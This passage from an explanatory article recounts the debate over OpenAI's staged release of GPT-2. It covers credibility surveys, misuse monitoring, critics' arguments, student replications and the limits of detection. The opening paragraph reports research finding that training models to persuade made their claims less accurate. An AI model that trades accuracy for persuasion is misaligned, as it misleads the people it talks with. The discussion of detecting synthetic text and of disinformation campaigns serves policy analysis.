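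The plateau may also be specific to single messages. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and other colleagues had 19 models argue with people in conversation, in experiments with about 77,000 participants. Larger models were again more persuasive, but size mattered less than how developers trained and instructed the model. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and changing its instructions increased it by up to 27%. The same methods made the models' claims less accurate.

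## How the results entered the release decision, and the dispute over staged release

OpenAI cited Kreps and McCain's surveys as a reason for caution in August 2019, although it still published the 774M-parameter version of GPT-2, and as a reason to publish the 1.5B-parameter version that November. Its main other reasons for publishing both times were that it had seen little sign of misuse and that other groups could copy the model. Many researchers thought OpenAI should never have withheld the model.

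### Caution in August, release in November

In its August post, OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers found a GPT-2 story credible. It also cited research showing that Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, could write news stories that were more plausible than propaganda written by people. OpenAI wrote that these results made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models," and it released the 774M model in the same post.

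The 72% figure came from the 355M version, which had been public since May. It gave reason for concern about later versions, but it did not measure how much 774M would add to the risk. OpenAI planned to publish 1.5B within a few months unless a partner's findings or malicious use of 774M changed its mind, and it did not say how serious either would have to be to do so.

In November 2019, OpenAI quoted the average credibility scores from the October test. It said the results made it "more inclined to release the 1.5B model," because the increase of 0.19 points over the 774M model seemed low.

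Comparing 1.5B with 774M was right for the decision OpenAI faced. Nobody could recall 774M once people had downloaded it, so publishing 1.5B could add only the harm that 774M did not already make possible. The same reasoning is risky as a general rule, though, because a developer that approves every increase below 0.2 could raise the average by a full point in about six releases without ever deciding that a full point was acceptable. Comparing each version with a fixed starting point as well would show the total increase, which from 355M to 1.5B was 0.84 in the 2019 figures and 0.28 in the journal article's.

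The 2019 figures also make the August release look worse than the November one. OpenAI published 774M before anyone had measured its advantage over 355M on unselected stories, and that advantage was much larger than the one OpenAI later called low. In the journal article, 774M has almost no advantage over 355M, so the disputed average for 355M matters for judging the August release but hardly affects the November comparison.

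A small gain in credibility could still bring a larger gain in harm. Kreps and McCain tested GPT-2 as OpenAI had built it, but anyone with the weights can fine-tune it, or train it further on chosen material. The Middlebury researchers did this with white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts. Solaiman and colleagues report that fine-tuning on narrow material tended to make the output seem more human. The credibility scores don't measure how much better a fine-tuned 1.5B model would be than a fine-tuned 774M model.

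By November, 774M was no longer the largest language model that people could download. OpenAI acknowledged that others had released larger ones since August and said it was completing its plan to give the field a test case of a full staged release. One of these was a copy of 1.5B made at Brown University. If the copy was about as good as the original, publishing the original added little risk, whatever the survey had found.

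### What OpenAI could see of misuse

Solaiman and colleagues divide potential misusers into three tiers. The lowest tier consists of people with few skills and resources, who may be ideologically motivated or just curious. The middle tier consists of people who can program well enough to build a malicious product, such as a web spam tool. The top tier consists of skilled, well-funded groups with long-term aims, such as state-sponsored ones.

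OpenAI watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organizing hate movements. It found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, including for spam and phishing, and a few explicit public plans, but no one writing code or documentation to carry them out. The people involved showed little technical understanding, and their discussions had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues believed that media attention after the February announcement had prompted the discussions, so the publicity around withholding the model may have drawn some of the interest that OpenAI feared.

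This monitoring covered the lower two tiers much better than the top one. Solaiman and colleagues thought the top tier was most likely to have the resources and motivation to misuse GPT-2, but admitted that its activities were hard to observe even with expert help. They knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models, but did not say for what purpose. OpenAI's statement that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse" is therefore reassuring about amateurs but is weak evidence about states.

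OpenAI also considered the good that people were doing with the smaller versions. Programmers had built a code-completion tool, Deep TabNine, on GPT-2, and the writing-software company Grammarly had published research on using it to correct grammar. Others used it for poetry, games and chatbots. Solaiman and colleagues expected larger versions to bring further benefits, though they did not measure how much 1.5B would improve any of these uses. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* describes a doctor at Imperial College London who adapted GPT-2 in 24 hours to write scientific abstracts, which could have happened much earlier if OpenAI had released the full model at once.

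### The case against withholding the model

Some of the earliest criticism of how OpenAI handled the release came from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. In February 2019, it objected that OpenAI had let a few journalists use the full model while refusing academics. Articles about a robot apocalypse followed, and independent researchers could not check them. EFF also noted that OpenAI had published only a bullet-point list of risks, without a rigorous assessment. The later work with partners answered part of this complaint, but only for the four institutions OpenAI had chosen.

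EFF also rejected OpenAI's description of the decision as "an experiment in responsible disclosure." Under responsible disclosure in computer security, a researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker first and the public after the maker has had time to fix it. No equivalent party could fix society's exposure to false text, and in February OpenAI had set no date for publishing the rest of GPT-2. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) describes how the analogy nevertheless shaped both sides of the debate. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, also criticized the delay.

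Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher, argued in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019) that secrecy suits destructive technologies such as nuclear weapons but not deceptive ones. Zhang reasoned that people who know about Photoshop are harder to fool with a doctored photograph, while knowing about a bomb does not protect anyone from it. Zhang also thought GPT-2 was too incoherent to be dangerous. In OpenAI's best-known sample, about a herd of unicorns, the animals have a single "distinctive horn" and are then "four-horned."

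Kreps and McCain's results are evidence against the claim that GPT-2's text was too poor to misuse. Their respondents read stories with worse mistakes than the one about the unicorns' horns, and most still found the hand-picked stories credible. Zhang had also judged GPT-2's unselected output from the wrong page of samples. After Alec Radford of OpenAI pointed this out, Zhang added a correction, writing that the unselected samples were much closer to the selected ones.

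Another Stanford researcher, Eric Zelikman, replied in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019). He worried less about long news stories than about short comments. A company or government could post thousands of different ones to fake public support, and GPT-2's tendency to contradict itself would hardly matter at that length. He doubted that people could adapt as they had to Photoshop, because most communication depends on language. He also thought the possible defenses were unattractive, since verifying every user would end anonymity and trusting only familiar people would create echo chambers. Kreps and McCain tested only news stories, so their work does not directly address this danger.

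Zelikman, who defended OpenAI's decision, gave some support to critics who suspected a publicity stunt. He argued that a flat refusal to publish would get more attention from lawmakers than a promise to wait a few months, and he considered this an advantage. The two sides were closer on timing. Zhang would have accepted a short delay if OpenAI had committed to a date, and Zelikman expected someone to put a similar model online within months anyway.

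Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, was undecided about staged release. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, estimated that copying the model would take at least a couple of months and cost around $100,000. He thought the delay would give people time to prepare but would not stop the most likely misuser, a foreign government running a disinformation campaign. It would mainly exclude small organizations that could have helped to build defenses. OpenAI reached a similar view by November, when Solaiman and colleagues wrote that staged release would mostly affect the low and middle tiers of potential misusers.

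### Students who copied GPT-2

Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on computers that Google let him use for free. He announced that he would release it on July 1, 2019, and invited people to change his mind. *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes his account of what followed. He talked with three OpenAI employees for an hour and remained unconvinced. He then spoke to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, and decided against release.

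Leahy still stood by most of his original arguments about GPT-2. He had come to believe that someone would eventually build a truly dangerous model, and that researchers needed to get used to respecting each other's safety concerns before then. He thought a researcher who delayed publication should not have to fear ridicule or the loss of a career advantage, even if the concern later proved mistaken. This argument doesn't depend on GPT-2 being dangerous, so evidence about GPT-2 can't easily refute it. It does assume that caution over a fairly harmless model makes caution more likely later, but false alarms could instead lead people to ignore warnings.

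Leahy gave up little by not releasing his model, because it was a poor copy of GPT-2. *Addendum: Evaluation of My Model* reports a perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, of 109 on LAMBADA, compared with 8.6 for GPT-2. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. Leahy did not think his model was as dangerous as even the smallest version OpenAI had published, and some commenters on LessWrong called his decision symbolic for that reason. He had already argued that someone might still use his model as a shortcut to a better one.

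The Brown University students replicated GPT-2, which Leahy had not managed to do, and published the result. In *OpenGPT-2* (2019), Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues explained that two master's students with no experience in language modeling had trained the model using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, which Google also provided. It predicted text about as well as the original on most of their tests. They argued that if they could do it, many others could, and that defenders needed such models to detect synthetic text. They had adapted Grover's published code, which made the model OpenAI was withholding easier to replicate.

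Their model appeared in August, shortly after OpenAI released the 774M model. Withholding the 1.5B model therefore kept a model of that size from the public for about six months, roughly three times Howard's minimum estimate. For the remaining two months or so, the delay kept only OpenAI's own version from the public.

Replication was still a weaker refutation of staged release than it seemed. OpenAI wrote in August that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, none of which had then publicly released a model as large as 1.5B. Hugging Face, an AI company, had also decided not to release some of its internal language models, and the Grover team published its model in steps. Solaiman and colleagues saw such decisions as signs that other laboratories were becoming more cautious. Some may have had commercial reasons to keep their models private, but one group with different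 views was enough to end the delay. *Pretrained AI Models* (2019) makes a related argument, that the social norms among developers make self-regulation inadequate.

### Whether publishing a generator helps to detect it

Rowan Zellers, who led the work on Grover, made a more technical argument for openness in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover* (2019). Grover could distinguish its own articles from human ones with 92% to 97% accuracy, and it flagged GPT-2's articles with 96% accuracy without having trained on them. Since a good generator was also a good detector, researchers needed Grover's weights to build defenses. Training the largest Grover cost only $35,000, so a serious adversary could afford to train a bigger model without them.

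At first, however, Zellers's team put only the smaller versions online and gave the largest to more than 30 research teams that applied for it. He called this vetting far from ideal because it took time and his team had made up the rules alone. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues later released the largest version to everyone, explaining on the project's code page that this would do little harm because several other large models had become public. OpenAI had reasoned similarly about the 1.5B version of GPT-2.

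Solaiman and colleagues replied that publishing a generator also makes misuse possible, while the defenses remain imperfect. The Middlebury researchers found that Grover became much worse at recognizing GPT-2's text after GPT-2 was fine-tuned. OpenAI also got better detection results by adapting RoBERTa, a language model not designed to write text, than by adapting a GPT-2 model of the same size, which showed that the best detector did not have to be a generator.

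A RoBERTa detector must still be trained on examples of GPT-2's writing, but OpenAI had published samples from all four versions in May. This weakens the claim that defenders needed the weights but does not refute it. OpenAI's detectors sometimes failed badly on text produced with sampling settings that were absent from their training data. With the weights, a defender can generate text under any settings and study fine-tuned versions.

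OpenAI released its detector along with the 1.5B model and reported an accuracy of about 95%. In August it had said that a working system would probably need 99.9% to 99.99%. The difference has a large effect because most text online in 2019 was written by people. If 1 article in 100 is synthetic and the detector is right 95% of the time for both synthetic and human text, then out of 10,000 articles it will correctly flag 95 synthetic ones and wrongly flag 495 human ones. About five in six flagged articles would be human-written. At 99.9% accuracy, about one in eleven would be. OpenAI therefore recommended combining detectors with human judgment and with metadata, such as how many accounts post from the same address.

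Writing for Brookings in 2020, Kreps and McCain called it fortunate that OpenAI had delayed releasing the full model so it could monitor use and put safeguards in place. They expected the problem to grow as more capable text generators appeared.

### Later judgments

Irene Solaiman, the first author of OpenAI's report, later moved to Hugging Face and placed GPT-2 in a longer history. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. Staged release is the second most closed. Developers can also keep the weights private and let people use a model on the developer's servers or through an API. OpenAI chose an API for GPT-3.

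Solaiman found that developers closed or restricted their language models more often after GPT-2's staged release, especially large companies with powerful models. EFF and Zhang had both warned of this in February 2019. The timing fits their prediction but does not prove that GPT-2 caused the change, because models were also becoming more expensive to build and more valuable to sell. The change lasted for years at OpenAI. Willison (2025) quotes its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, describing a planned open language model as "our first since GPT-2."

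Leaks can also cut a staged release short. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on its own servers before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days. Solaiman writes that serious research on a system's social effects usually takes weeks, months or years. Most of the Cornell work on GPT-2 could not have been done in 12 days.

In 2024, Jack Clark, another author of the report, compared the decision to investing, where someone can be right about what will happen and still be unlikely to time it correctly (quoted in Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*). By then, GPT-2 had become much cheaper to copy. *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024) reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had shown how to retrain the smallest version for $20.

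In March 2025, OpenAI criticized its own handling of GPT-2 in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company wrote that it had once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people across most tasks, to arrive in a sudden leap. It had therefore treated the systems of the time, such as GPT-2, with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power." It now believed in "iterative deployment," which means releasing each system and learning from its use how to make the next one safe.

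Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI before leaving, accused the company of "rewriting history" (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). Defending his own work, he argued that the gradual release of GPT-2 had already been iterative deployment (The Decoder, 2025, *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*).

The 2019 documents support Brundage on the period from May onward, when OpenAI released a version, watched how people used it and let the findings inform the next release. OpenAI described iterative deployment the same way in 2025. The documents support him less on February, when OpenAI had announced no such sequence. In the 2025 passage, OpenAI's page says that the company "initially" did not release GPT-2. The version quoted by thezvi in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* omits "initially",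 so it doesn't indicate that OpenAI later published the whole model, which it did within nine months.

Solaiman and colleagues conceded in 2019 that threats from less skilled misusers were "not as immediate as we previously thought." The staged release could still have been a reasonable precaution, because OpenAI could not have known in February how forums would react or how readers would rate the stories.

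The absence of visible misuse cannot show whether the delay helped. OpenAI would have seen no misuse if the delay had worked, but also if GPT-2 had been of little use to propagandists or if the most capable ones had avoided detection. The Brown copy is the closest thing to a test, because it made a model of the same size available more than two months before OpenAI did, and OpenAI still reported no strong evidence of misuse in November. This suggests that publishing 1.5B somewhat earlier would not have caused an immediate wave of false news. But the period was short, and the state-backed groups that observers considered most likely to misuse the model were also the hardest for them to detect.
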